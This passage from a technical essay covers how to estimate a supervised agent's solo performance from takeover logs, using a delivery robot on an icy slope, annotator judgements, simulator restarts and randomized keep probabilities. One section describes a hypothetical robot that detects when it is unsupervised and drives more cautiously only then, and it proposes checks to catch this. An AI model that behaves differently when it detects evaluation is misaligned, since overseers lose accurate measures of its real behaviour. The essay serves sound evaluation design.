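On the slope, giving each action a share of ½ makes b⁺ equal to ½ for both. The human's descent has a weight of zero because the robot would never creep along the kerb, and the judgement has a weight of 1/½ = 2. Each slope delivery therefore contributes ½ × 2 × j = j. The estimate for the whole log is

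0.855 + 0.1 × j

which is 0.885 if j averages 0.30. The method has put the annotators' judgement in the place of V_π(slope).

The estimate is unbiased under two conditions. First, every action the agent might take must have some chance of appearing in the combined data, either because someone took it or annotated it. Second, the judgements must be right on average for every state and action. The first condition is weaker than ordinary overlap, and a fixed takeover rule can satisfy it.

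Annotators don't have to cover every delivery, as long as they choose descents at random. If they annotate a random 200 of the 1,000 descents, b⁺ for driving straight down falls to 0.1. Each annotated descent then contributes 5j and the others contribute nothing, so the average is still j. If they instead annotate only the 200 gentlest descents, where the robot would succeed 60% of the time, the estimate is 0.915, even though every judgement is right.

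Annotation is harder in longer tasks because annotators must predict all the reward from the alternative action to the end of the episode, assuming that the agent stays in control. A supervisor might know that the robot would skid, but not how it would then react. Longer episodes also require more judgements. Annotating four alternative actions at every step of 10,000 episodes of 200 steps would take 8 million judgements, so a company would probably annotate only takeovers.

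### What biased annotators do to the estimate

Write ε(s,a) for the average judgement minus the true average outcome. Tang and Wiens show that the resulting bias is

E_s[ Σ_a π(a|s) · δ(s,a) · ε(s,a) ]

where

δ(s,a) = 1 − λ̄(a|s,a) · b(a|s) / b⁺(a|s)

This δ is the fraction of the information about an action that comes from annotations instead of real outcomes. If every alternative is annotated and all shares are equal, δ simplifies to 1 − b(a|s).

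At the crossing, the executed policy drives on 40% of the time, so real outcomes remove 40% of any error in the annotators' judgements about driving on. On the icy slope, b is zero for driving straight down, so δ is 1 and real outcomes remove none of the error. If the annotators believe that the robot would succeed 50% of the time when the true rate is 30%, the estimate is too high by 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02.

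Random disagreement between annotators is much less harmful. If individual judgements about the slope vary by 30 percentage points around the truth, the average of 1,000 independent judgements will typically be off by about one point. This error changes the estimate of the robot's value by only 0.001. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the annotators share.

Supervisors may well share a bias. They take over because they expect the robot to fail, and they never see what would have happened if they hadn't. One partial check is to ask them to predict the robot's success rate on damp slopes, where it drives itself and succeeds 70% of the time. A supervisor who says 40% is too pessimistic there, but even one who correctly says 70% might still be wrong about ice.

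Tang and Wiens tested the method on simulated problems, with no human annotators. One test had two states, and in one of them the target policy always took an action that the logging policy never took, as on the slope. The target policy's true value was 1.5. Importance sampling underestimated this by 1 on average, and adding the annotations as extra data gave a bias of 0.2. The new estimator had no bias, but it used annotations drawn from the true rewards.

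They also used a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They generated 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each and estimated the value of several treatment policies:

| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation with true values | Correct on whether a policy beats the logged one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.596 | 76.5% |
| Perfect annotations added as extra episodes | 0.128 | 0.089 | 50.0% |
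| New estimator, annotators assume the logged policy continues | 0.070 | 0.961 | 86.8% |
| The same, with a correction | 0.028 | 0.979 | 90.1% |
| New estimator, perfect annotations | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |

The third row describes a likely mistake. A clinician asked about a different treatment may assume that normal care resumes afterwards, and a robot's supervisor might imagine that a human steps in to rescue the robot after one bad move. The correction is to fit a model to the logged data, use it to estimate the difference between the two assumptions, and subtract that difference from each judgement.

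These results with biased annotators are encouraging, but they don't carry over well to a fixed takeover rule. The logged policy took the best action 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise, so every action had some chance of appearing. The log therefore contained real outcomes to offset the annotators' errors and to fit the correction model. On the slope, the correction model would have no examples of driving straight down.

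In a follow-up, *CANDOR*, Mandyam and Tang (2024) warn that imperfect annotations can make an estimate worse than using none. They propose combining annotations with doubly robust estimation, and report that one such strategy was the most robust to inaccurate annotations and poor reward models in their healthcare tests. On the slope, though, a doubly robust estimator would have no real outcomes to use in correcting an annotator's mistake.

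### Restarting the agent in a simulator

With a simulator restart, nobody has to guess. The company recreates the moment of the takeover in a simulator and lets the agent continue from there. The agent chooses its own actions, and the simulator calculates the consequences, including every later state the agent would reach. If the simulator is right, the company can answer all three of its questions about R.

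In that case, each restart from state s gives an unbiased estimate of V_π(s), the only unknown in the equation that splits the agent's value at the first takeover. Suppose the company restarts the robot from a random 200 of its 1,000 slope takeovers and it gets down 60 times. Its estimated success rate on the slope is then 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.03. The robot's estimated value is 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885, and the limited number of restarts adds an error of only about 0.003.

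The restarts must begin where first takeovers happened, in the right proportions, and at the moment of takeover, before the human has changed anything. The log provides everything up to that point, so the simulator only has to reproduce the rest of the delivery, including the most dangerous part.

Two 2026 benchmarks restart robot policies from states like these. Their success rates are useful evidence of how well agents handle difficult states, but they don't directly estimate V_π for any supervisor's takeover states.

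### FailPoint-X

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied one version of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The tasks were simulated household jobs, such as putting a book into a desk caddy, at five levels of difficulty. The robot first worked without human help. A run counted as a failure if it took more than 1.5 times as long as an average human demonstration. After screening, the dataset contained 629 failures, with 245 for training and 384 held out for testing.

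The exact start of a failure is often hard to identify, so an annotator marked an interval for each one, usually 10 to 40 frames long. The interval ran from the earliest frame where the failure might have started to a frame by which it had certainly happened. For each training failure used, a computer drew ten random frames from the interval, and a human took over from each of them. Choosing the frames at random avoids one problem with ordinary takeover logs, where the moment of takeover depends on what the supervisor noticed.

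To restore a frame, the software puts back the recorded layout and the simulator's full physical state, and reconstructs the gripper's control state from the preceding actions. In the tests, it checks that the restored physical state exactly equals the recorded one. Every policy then starts from the middle of the same 384 held-out intervals, with three random seeds for each. In the main results, the policy has 1,200 steps, or one minute, to finish the job.

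The unchanged policy succeeded in 22.2% of restarts at the three easier levels and 7.6% at the two harder ones. It succeeded about 58% of the time from ordinary starting positions at the easier levels. It also succeeded in at least one of three attempts at 86 of the 240 restart points in those levels, so some of the original failures were partly bad luck.

The dataset also allows a rough comparison of human and policy success rates, which a log with a fixed takeover rule can't provide. At the easier levels, the human succeeded in about 88% of attempts, while the policy succeeded in 23.2% with the same limit of 1,800 steps. This suggests that taking over raises the success rate by about 65 percentage points in these states, although the human and the policy faced different failures of the same tasks.

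The main purpose of *FailPoint-X* was to find out whether training on human recoveries helps:

| Policy | Success from held-out failures, easier levels | Success from ordinary starts, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| More training on the original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Trained on human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix of both | 45.3% | 27.5% |

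Training on recoveries raised success after a failure by 29.4 percentage points (95% interval 16.9 to 44.7) compared with more training on the original demonstrations. But success from ordinary starts fell by 30.0 points compared with the unchanged policy, partly because the retrained policy moved more slowly, like the human operator, and often ran out of time.

Nobody takes over during the runs from ordinary starts, so their success rate is the agent's value, V(π). The restarts measure V_π(s) in a set of difficult states. A company that looked only at restarts would conclude that training had greatly improved the robot, even though it now failed most ordinary jobs. Retraining also changes the agent's policy, so old logs no longer show how often the robot reaches such states.

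### RoboRecover

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds difficult states by replaying actions. The simulator returns to the start of a recorded run and repeats every action up to a chosen moment, called the recovery point. The policy under test then takes over and tries to finish the original task. To check the replay, the researchers required the gripper and the objects to be within 2 mm of their recorded positions and the camera images to be nearly identical.

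The benchmark has 2,000 of these scenarios, split equally between two simulation platforms. On one of them, LIBERO, the policy UnifoLM succeeded 98.83% of the time from ordinary starts but only 48.00% from recovery points. Another policy, π0.5, did worse from ordinary starts (94.17%) but better from recovery points (64.40%). A high success rate from ordinary starts is therefore not enough to show that an agent can recover well.

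The two figures for UnifoLM are compatible because it may rarely get into such trouble. If it succeeds 48% of the time from these states, it fails 52% of the time. It fails in only 1.17% of runs from ordinary starts, so it can reach these states in at most 0.0117/0.52, or about 2%, of those runs.

The 48% figure would be a poor estimate of UnifoLM's success in a real supervisor's takeover states, partly because the natural scenarios come from failed runs and the annotators discarded any moment from which the policy later recovered. A supervisor has to decide before knowing how the run will end, so some takeovers interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

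Selecting failures lowers the measured success rate even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose half of the 1,000 icy slopes are mild, with a 50% success rate, and half are severe, with a 10% success rate. The average is 30%. If the robot drove down all of them, it would fail on 250 mild slopes and 450 severe ones. Restarting it at the top of only those 700 slopes would give

(250 × 0.50 + 450 × 0.10) / 700 ≈ 24%

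because severe slopes make up more of the failures than of the takeovers. *FailPoint-X* also selects failed runs, so the same caution applies to its 22.2%.

The second reason is that the researchers filtered scenarios by difficulty. Four policies tried each candidate scenario five times, and the researchers kept it only if 2 to 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. This makes sense for a benchmark, because scenarios that every policy passes or every policy fails don't help to compare them. But real takeovers include hopeless situations and false alarms. Suppose 550 of the icy slopes are hopeless, the robot always succeeds on 150, and it has an even chance on the other 300. Its true success rate is again 30%, but a filter that kept only the middle group would make it 50%. The two kinds of selection can bias the result in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the published figures which effect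 is larger.

Most of the LIBERO test scenarios were also created deliberately. In 127 of the 200, the researchers had added random errors to the robot's movements during the first 150 steps, and in 31 a person had steered the robot into difficulty. Only 42 came from policies' own failures, including 5 from UnifoLM. UnifoLM succeeded in 72% of its attempts at those five scenarios, but they are too few to draw strong conclusions about how it handles its own failures.

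The restarts should use the agent the company wants to judge. On the other platform, RoboTwin, every scenario came from a failed run. Policies there recovered from their own failures 15% to 20% of the time, while the best alternative policy succeeded 58% to 70% of the time from the same states. Part of this gap probably comes from selecting states where the original policy had already failed, but policies clearly differ in which situations they can handle.

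The timing of the restart also affects the measured success rate. Starting π0.5 just 30 steps before the LIBERO recovery points raised its success rate from 64.4% to 74.0%. A cautious supervisor takes over earlier than a relaxed one, so the agent may do better from the cautious supervisor's takeover states. Restarting at the point where a failure became obvious would then underestimate the agent's success rate from those states.

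### When the simulator is wrong

In both benchmarks, the original runs took place in the same simulator as the restarts. Restarting from a company's log of real streets is harder, because the company must first work out the physical state from sensor data. The sensors may locate the robot to within a few centimetres but not measure the thickness of the ice.

Small errors in a simulator's physics can change the outcome. A robot can brake to a stop on a slope only if the coefficient of friction, which measures grip, is greater than the tangent of the slope's angle. For a slope of 6 degrees, the tangent is about 0.105, so a simulated robot could stop with a coefficient of 0.11 but would keep sliding with 0.10.

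Gao and colleagues describe robots that practised opening a cabinet in an exact digital copy. The robots succeeded 100% of the time in the simulator but only 25% of the time on the real cabinet. They could have learned to exploit the copy's flaws during training, so the gap may be smaller for a robot trained elsewhere. The result still shows that success in a simulator can greatly overstate success in the real world.

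Real-world data can improve a simulator's physics. In another experiment that Gao and colleagues report, researchers used less than four minutes of real motion data to choose between simulated versions of a robot. Eight of the ten policies trained with the best match could grasp in the real world, compared with none trained with the worst. But calibration requires data on the relevant physics. The company can check whether its simulator reproduces the human's 90% success rate on ice and the robot's 70% on damp slopes. Neither check covers driving on ice at normal speed, so the restart still relies on extrapolation.

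A company that is unsure about the friction can run the restarts with several plausible values. If the robot's success rate on the slope ranges from 5% to 75% across these runs, the robot's value ranges from 0.860 to 0.930. This range is narrower than the worst-case range of 0.855 to 0.955, but it is only as reliable as the friction values and the rest of the simulator.

People are even harder to reproduce. Suppose a pedestrian crossed the slope while the human was driving slowly down it. The pedestrian's path was partly a response to that driving. If the simulator replays the same path with a faster robot, the robot might reach the crossing point earlier and miss the pedestrian, or hit someone who would have heard it coming and waited. The simulator therefore needs a model of how pedestrians react to a fast robot, and the log contains no examples of that on ice.

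Both benchmarks also clear the agent's memory. In *RoboRecover*, the policy's history starts at the recovery point, and *FailPoint-X* resets stored observations and empties the queue of planned actions. Clearing the queue probably makes little difference in *FailPoint-X*, because the policy plans only half a second of movement at a time. But a robot that steers using the last ten seconds of video would never have an empty memory halfway through a delivery in normal use. Clearing its memory might erase its record of the ice it had already detected, or might keep it from repeating a mistake. A company could avoid this by saving the agent's memory at takeover, or by feeding it the recorded observations from before the takeover without carrying out the actions it proposes.

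## Giving the agent a known chance to keep control

A company can see how its robot handles the icy slope only by letting it drive there, but it doesn't have to do so every time. If a computer randomly leaves the robot in control on a small, known share of slope deliveries, the log will include results of driving straight down ice, and the company will know exactly how much weight to give them.

### The design

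The keep probability, κ, is the chance that the agent stays in control where a takeover would otherwise occur. The procedure has five steps:

1. Detect the takeover state. Either software recognises it or the supervisor presses a button to take over.
2. Draw once. A computer picks a random number that leaves the agent in control with probability κ.
3. Record κ, the result of the draw and the state.
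4. Follow the draw. If the agent wins, it keeps control for the whole risky passage, here from the top of the slope to the bottom. Otherwise the human takes over as usual.
5. Weight the episode. It counts 1/κ times if the agent won the draw, zero times if the human took over, and once if it never reached a takeover state.

On the slope, g is now 1 − κ instead of 1, so the executed policy is (1 − κ)·h + κ·π, which restores overlap.

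With κ = 0.05, the robot can expect to keep control on about 50 of its 1,000 slope deliveries. Each counts 20 times, so together they stand for all 1,000. If the robot succeeds on 15 of them, the estimate is

(8,550 + 20 × 15) / 10,000 = 0.885

which is the robot's true value.

To see why this works on average, let K be 1 if the agent wins the draw and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the result the episode would have if the agent stayed in control. The log contains Y only when K = 1, so a slope episode contributes (K/κ)·Y. The draw ignores everything about the situation, which makes K independent of Y. Therefore

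E[(K/κ) · Y] = (E[K]/κ) · E[Y] = (κ/κ) · E[Y] = V_π(slope)

The estimate is unbiased for any κ above zero, however small.

The calculation doesn't use π or h, so the company doesn't need a shadow log. It also works when the supervisor reacts to things the sensors miss. In the earlier example, takeovers looked random but weren't, because the human could see black ice. With this method, the human can use any information to decide that a takeover is due, because a computer then draws at random whether the agent keeps control.

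When the robot keeps control, the log now also records where it ends up, including how often, if ever, it comes down the slope at an angle to the gate.

An analyst who knows π can sometimes learn more from the same log. Suppose the human at the obstacle always brakes, while the agent brakes with probability 0.4 and swerves with probability 0.6. With κ = 0.05, the executed policy brakes with probability 0.97 and swerves with probability 0.03. Action-based weights are then 0.4/0.97 ≈ 0.41 for braking and 0.6/0.03 = 20 for swerving. Because the human's braking now counts as evidence about the agent's, the variance of the weights is about 40% lower than when counting only the passages the agent kept, falling from 19 to about 11. This doesn't help with the delivery robot, because it never takes the same action as the human on the slope.

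### Accuracy and cost

Because K is 0 or 1, squaring the weight gives K/κ², which averages 1/κ. The variance of the estimate from n episodes is therefore

(1/n) · [ σ² + p · (1/κ − 1) · E(Y² | slope) ]

where σ² is the variance of a single result when the agent always drives alone and p is the share of episodes that reach the slope. For the delivery robot with κ = 0.05, this is (0.102 + 0.1 × 19 × 0.30)/10,000, which gives a standard error of about 0.008.

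On each passage where the robot keeps control, it succeeds 30% of the time instead of the human's 90%, which loses 0.6 of a delivery on average. The last column of the table gives the upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the rate per descent of rare catastrophes, such as injuring a pedestrian, when none have been seen.

| κ | Slope passages kept | Standard error of the robot's value | Extra failed deliveries | Highest catastrophe rate if none occurs |
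|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.018 | 6 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.008 | 30 | 6% |
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.005 | 120 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 600 | 0.3% |

Even ten kept passages are useful for some purposes, such as telling the 30% robot from the 80% robot, which produced identical logs under the fixed takeover rule. If a company guessed "80% robot" whenever it saw six or more successes, and "30% robot" otherwise, it would be wrong less than 5% of the time, whichever robot it had.

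Ruling out catastrophes is much harder. After fifty safe descents, the catastrophe rate could still be as high as about 6% per descent, which would mean about 60 catastrophes per 10,000 deliveries once the supervisor was gone. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 descents without a catastrophe, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The accuracy of the slope estimate depends on the number of kept passages rather than on κ itself. Setting κ to 0.01 and logging 50,000 deliveries gives the same 50 passages, the same 30 expected failures and nearly the same standard error as setting it to 0.05 and logging 10,000. A low κ spreads the failures over a longer period, which gives the company more time to notice that something is wrong, but it doesn't reduce the number of failures needed for a given accuracy. Halving the uncertainty about the slope takes four times as many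 passages and four times as many failures.

The company can get a slightly more precise estimate by multiplying the robot's success rate among its kept passages by the share of deliveries that reach the slope, instead of weighting each success by 20. This lowers the standard error from 0.008 to about 0.007. It also makes the answer independent of how the company scores deliveries. If a success scored 0 and a failure −1, the plain weighted estimate would have a standard error of 0.012, because the robot fails on the slope more often than it succeeds.

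### One draw for the whole passage

Making a new draw at every step looks simpler, but it almost never shows what the agent would do alone. Suppose the descent involves five decisions and the agent independently keeps control at each with probability 0.05. It then controls the whole descent with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 times in 10 million. In 1,000 slope deliveries, the company would almost certainly see no descent controlled entirely by the agent, and any it did see would have a weight of 3.2 million.

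The company could raise the probability, but to get complete descents 5% of the time, it would have to leave the agent in control at each step with probability 0.55. The agent would then make about 2.7 of the five decisions in an average descent, compared with 0.25 under a single draw. That is eleven times as much robot driving on ice for the same number of complete descents, and much of it would end with the human taking over partway down.

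Rawat gives a small example of this in which the logging policy keeps or replaces an engine with probability one half in each of four periods. The target policy is deterministic. Only one of twelve logged runs matches the target policy throughout, so it gets a weight of 16 and the other eleven get zero. The resulting estimate is 2.97, while the true value is 2.05. The variance of the weights rises from 3 for two periods to 1,023 for ten. If a single draw with probability one half covered the whole passage, the variance would be 1 regardless of the passage's length.

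*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) offers a continuous version of step-level draws, in which takeovers happen at random times and at a rate that rises after incidents. If the rate were a constant 0.3 per second, the AI would keep control for a whole ten-second passage with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. A recorded rate could therefore serve as κ, but most passages would again include driving by both the human and the AI.

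Step-level draws are a good way to measure the effect of a single decision. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, describe trials that randomise each participant hundreds or thousands of times. Their main example, HeartSteps, measures how a single activity suggestion affects the number of steps a participant walks in the following hour, averaged over earlier suggestions. For the robot, the equivalent would be the effect of letting it steer for one more second. That could help to time a handover, but the company wants to know about the whole descent.

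Sometimes a trial makes several random draws within the period over which it measures an outcome. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) develops a method for this case that gives more precise estimates than ordinary weighting. The improvement is largest when the period contains many decisions or treatment is likely, which is also when ordinary weighting works worst.

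The same problem can return over a whole episode. If a route has two icy slopes and each has its own draw, the robot keeps control on both in only one of every 400 deliveries on average at κ = 0.05. The company can avoid this by storing the result of the first draw and using it again on the second slope.

### Varying the keep probability

The proof does not require κ to be the same everywhere. In micro-randomised trials, the probability of treatment can already depend on anything previously recorded about the participant, though some trials keep it fixed. In BariFit, a trial that *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) uses as an example, participants had a 0.5 chance of a food-tracking reminder every morning for 112 days.

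The analyst must then weight each passage by the κ in force at its own draw. Suppose the company uses κ = 0.05 for 500 slope deliveries in autumn, when the robot succeeds 50% of the time, and cuts it to 0.01 for 500 in winter, when the robot succeeds 10% of the time. On average, it keeps 25 autumn passages and 5 winter ones, with 13 successes between them. The raw success rate is 13/30, or 43%. With weights of 20 and 100, the estimate is

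(20 × 12.5 + 100 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.30

which is correct for the two seasons together.

A company can also choose κ to get the most accuracy for a given amount of harm. Write σ(s) for the standard deviation of the robot's results in state s and c(s) for the extra harm expected when the robot keeps control there. If the analyst averages the kept passages within each state, the variance is proportional to the sum of p(s)·σ(s)²/κ(s) and the harm to the sum of p(s)·κ(s)·c(s), where p(s) is the share of episodes that reach s. Minimising the first for a fixed total of the second gives

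κ(s) proportional to σ(s)/√c(s)

A slope where failures do four times as much harm should therefore have half the keep probability. But σ and c are unknown until the robot has driven there, so the first values have to be guesses.

Someone has to deliberately hold the keep probability κ above zero, because a system designed to reduce harm tends to push it toward zero. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI learns when to ask for help while a simulated human learns when to oversee. In risky states, the rates of asking and overseeing both began around 85% and approached 100% within 50 rounds of training. By the end, the human oversaw at least 98% of risky states in all ten runs. This is sensible supervision, but the resulting keep probability of at most 2% came from training rather than from anyone's choice.

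### Excluding the worst states

A company may refuse to let its robot attempt the most dangerous slopes at all. Suppose these account for 200 of the 1,000 slope deliveries, and the robot would succeed on 10% of them and on 35% of the other 800. The company sets κ to zero on the worst slopes and 0.05 on the rest. It keeps about 40 passages, which show that the robot succeeds 35% of the time where it has a chance to drive. The robot's value is then

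0.855 + 0.08 × 0.35 + 0.02 × x = 0.883 + 0.02x

where x is its unknown success rate on the worst slopes. The worst-case range runs from 0.883 to 0.903. It is 0.02 wide, which is exactly the share of excluded episodes, compared with 0.1 under the fixed rule.

This may be enough for a decision. A company that needs a value of 0.90 could get it only if the robot succeeded on at least 85% of the slopes too dangerous to try. If the company assumes the robot does no better there than on the milder slopes, the upper limit falls to 0.890.

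Liao and colleagues build exclusions like this into their trials with an availability rule. HeartSteps sends nothing when the phone's sensors suggest that the participant is driving or already walking, or when the participant has switched the messages off for 4, 8 or 12 hours. At other times, the design sends a suggestion with probability 0.4, which averages about two a day, to limit the burden on participants. Rawat gives the probability in the completed trial as 0.6. Liao and colleagues define the effect only for available moments, because they aren't interested in a treatment's effect when giving it would be unethical.

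That reasoning fits a company that will always keep a human for the worst slopes. It would never use an estimate of the robot's performance there, just as nobody plans to send activity suggestions to people who are driving. But a company that intends to remove the human can't exclude those slopes, because its robot will have to handle them.

Treatment can also change who is available later. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) gives a sample-size formula that assumes this doesn't happen, and notes that the assumption fails if recent treatments burden participants and make them unavailable. Likewise, a robot that damages a wheel on one slope may reach the next slope in a condition the company excludes. The share of excluded episodes would then depend on how often the robot had kept control earlier, and the 2% measured during the trial could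 be too low for a robot driving alone.

### Randomising near the threshold

Tie-breaker designs randomize only the borderline cases. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) describes the simplest version, which uses two thresholds instead of one. Everyone above the upper threshold gets the treatment, nobody below the lower one does, and treatment is random for those in between.

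Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, wanted to measure the effects of customer rewards and scholarships, which organisations prefer to give to the highest-ranked people. They assume that half of the people get the treatment, that ranks are evenly spread, and that results follow one straight line with treatment and another without. If a share Δ of people in the middle enter the random draw, the precision relative to a single sharp threshold is

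1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

The draw also gives some treatments to people who benefit less. In this model, the organisation therefore loses a share Δ² of the benefit from targeting.

| Share randomised (Δ) | Precision relative to a sharp threshold | Benefit of targeting lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| One third | 1.63 | 11% |
| Two thirds | 3.07 | 44% |
| 1 | 4 | 100% |

Randomising the middle third is worthwhile, since it raises precision by 63% and loses only a ninth of the benefit. The loss is small because the choice of treatment matters least for people near the threshold.

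The states where mistakes do the least harm also reveal the least about danger. If the human normally takes over above a difficulty score of 0.6, the company could randomise who has control on slopes scoring between 0.5 and 0.7. This would show how the robot handles slopes scoring up to 0.7, but the human would still always take over on the icy slope, which scores 0.8. Predicting the robot's success there would mean extending a linear trend beyond the data, and the trend is likely to change on ice.

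Owen and Varian mention that an experimenter could avoid this by using treatment probabilities of ε, 0.5 and 1 − ε, where ε is small, instead of 0, 0.5 and 1. In their model this doesn't improve precision, but it allows an analysis that relies on the random draws instead of on fitted straight lines. At the dangerous end of the scale, ε is a keep probability, the chance that the agent keeps control.

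Their three-level design also depends on treating half of the cases, while takeovers occur in only a tenth of deliveries. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) finds large advantages in using other designs when the treated share isn't one half or the scores aren't symmetrical. If the probability of treatment cannot fall as the score rises, there is always an optimal design with two probabilities, one on each side of a threshold. The keep-probability design has this shape, with the human taking over with probability 0 on ordinary deliveries and 1 − κ on the slope. It may not be the best such design, because the best one can have a different threshold and some randomness on both sides.

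### Designing the trial around a safety limit

A company could instead fix how much extra harm it will accept and look for the most informative way to collect data within that limit. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) calculate the behaviour policy that gives the lowest-variance estimate among those whose expected cost is at most (1 + ε) times the target policy's. They prove that the estimate is unbiased and no more variable than one from running the target policy.

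They tested the method with ε = 0, so the cost of collecting data could not exceed the cost of running the target policy. In a simulated grid with 1,000 states, the method's cost per episode was 14% lower than the target policy's, while that of an earlier method that ignored safety was 60% higher. The new method also needed fewer episodes. Reaching the same accuracy took a total cost of 1,000 with the target policy, 880 with the earlier method and 425 with the new one. In five simulated robot tasks, the reduction in cost ranged from 25% to 57%.

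These are large savings, but the limit is in the wrong place for takeovers. The target policy here is the robot driving alone, which fails on 70% of slopes. Data collection that fails equally often satisfies the limit, so it would permit κ = 1. A company would want to compare the trial with the human's 10% failure rate instead:

0.1 × (1 − κ) + 0.7 × κ ≤ (1 + ε) × 0.1, which means κ ≤ ε/6

Setting κ to 0.05 then requires accepting 30% more failures on the slope, or about 5% more over all deliveries.

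The method also needs earlier data to estimate the value and cost of each action. A log recorded under a fixed takeover rule has no such data for driving straight down ice. When earlier data are too scarce, Chen and colleagues recommend running the target policy as a safe fallback, which on the slope would mean sending the robot down every time.

*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) measures safety against a default policy already known to be acceptable, which suits takeovers much better. After every episode, the running total of a safety score must be at least (1 − α) times what the default would have earned. Each episode under the default adds a little to a safety budget, and riskier episodes use it up. When the budget runs out, the system returns to the default until the budget recovers.

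If the default is that the human always takes over and the score counts successful deliveries, α = 0.003 allows about 28 extra failures in 10,000 deliveries. This is enough for about 47 kept passages, close to the design with κ = 0.05.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that a safety limit can make efficient evaluation impossible. Their example has a safe default action with predictable rewards, a second action that is slightly safer and equally predictable, and an unsafe third action with highly variable rewards. An accurate estimate needs many trials of the third action, but the default must be run before each one to build up the budget. No method can meet the limit and still approach the accuracy of unrestricted data collection at the rate they want. The icy slope presents the same problem, because the action the company most needs to observe is the one that uses up the budget.

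Their method can't replace the random draw. It assumes that the probabilities of moving from one state to another are known, and on the slope they are not. It also chooses actions by a deterministic rule, to avoid breaking the safety limit through bad luck, so it lacks the protection a random draw gives against unrecorded influences.

Stopping when the budget runs out also needs care, because it can bias the reported success rate. Suppose the company ends the trial at the robot's first failure and reports the share of kept passages that succeeded. For a robot with a true success rate of 30%, that share would average about 17%, because every such trial ends on a failure. Rawat describes methods for experiments whose probabilities change in response to earlier results, but they require a known probability above zero at every draw. Lowering κ after a failure is therefore easier to correct for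 than stopping.

### When the human overrides the draw

A supervisor who sees the robot sliding towards a wall will probably intervene, even if the draw left the agent in control. This is the right thing to do, but it prevents the trial from collecting the outcomes it was designed to measure.

Suppose the robot wins 50 draws and, left alone, would succeed on 15 of the descents. The supervisor overrides the draw on 25 of them. The robot would have recovered by itself on 5 of those and failed on 20, and the human saves 18 of the 25 parcels. On the remaining 25 descents, the robot succeeds 10 times. The estimate depends on how the analyst treats the overrides:

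| Treatment of the 25 overrides | Success rate on the slope | Robot's value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10/25 = 40% | 0.895 |
| Use the logged results | 28/50 = 56% | 0.911 |
| Count them all as failures | 10/50 = 20% | 0.875 |
| Count them all as successes | 35/50 = 70% | 0.925 |

The true success rate is 30%. Leaving the overrides out removes the descents that were going worst, and using the logged results credits the robot with the human's rescues. Only the last two rows are valid, as the ends of a range. That range is 0.05 wide, half the width under the fixed takeover rule, because half of the kept passages have no outcome for the robot.

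An emergency override creates another state, further down the slope, where the agent always loses control, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale. A second draw at that point would restore overlap but would sometimes leave a robot sliding towards someone. The company would do better to accept the range and keep overrides rare by excluding the worst slopes in advance. If an automatic brake intervenes, and the company plans to keep it after removing the supervisor, there is no gap because the brake is part of the policy under evaluation.

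Supervisors may also veto a draw before the descent begins, but they should have to do so before they know the result. The company can then count every slope they declare too dangerous and treat it as having κ = 0. If supervisors wait until the robot has won the draw, the log contains only the vetoes on winning draws. With 200 slopes that a supervisor would consider too dangerous and κ = 0.05, that is about 10 vetoes instead of 200, so the company has a much rougher idea of how many slopes it knows nothing about.

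### When the agent can detect the draw

The proof assumes that the robot drives in a kept passage as it would with no supervisor. This assumption could fail if the robot can detect that it has won the draw. Suppose the navigation system receives a status message when the trial is under way, and the robot has learned to creep along the kerb whenever that message arrives. It would succeed on 90% of its kept passages, and the estimate would be 0.945 instead of 0.885.

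Clues such as a message, a pause while the computer makes the draw, or a person standing by with a hand on the controls are harmful because they would disappear with the supervisor. A robot might also detect that the human hasn't taken over where a takeover usually happens. This clue is harmless because it doesn't separate the trial from normal use, where a robot with no supervisor would detect the same thing on every slope.

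The company can run the draw on a separate computer, send the result only to the system that switches control, and make the switch take equally long either way. It can then use a shadow log to check for leaks. The draw is random, so the robot's first action in passages where it keeps control should have the same distribution as its first proposal in passages where the human takes over. If it proposes driving straight down in every takeover but slows down in half of the passages where it keeps control, it has probably detected the draw. An agent that learns during the trial raises further problems because takeovers may also change its training.

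### The risk to other people

The main objection to the design is that it deliberately withholds help. On 50 slopes, a supervisor who expects the robot to fail has to let it go ahead. About 30 deliveries fail that would otherwise have succeeded. If a failure can injure someone, the company has chosen to run that risk to collect data, and pedestrians at the bottom of the slope haven't agreed to the trial even if the customer has.

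One defense of withholding takeovers at random is that nobody knows whether they help, so withholding one wrongs nobody. This defense is weakest in the states where supervisors are most confident that the agent will crash. The log under a fixed rule doesn't settle whether takeovers help, but the company also has the judgment of its supervisors, who take over because they have good reason to expect a crash.

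A better reply compares the trial with what the company would do without it. Removing the supervisor without a trial would cause about 600 extra failures in every 10,000 deliveries, against 30 in the trial. If the company is seriously considering this, the trial prevents far more harm than it causes. If the supervisor will stay whatever the results, the trial causes 30 failures for very little benefit and is hard to justify.

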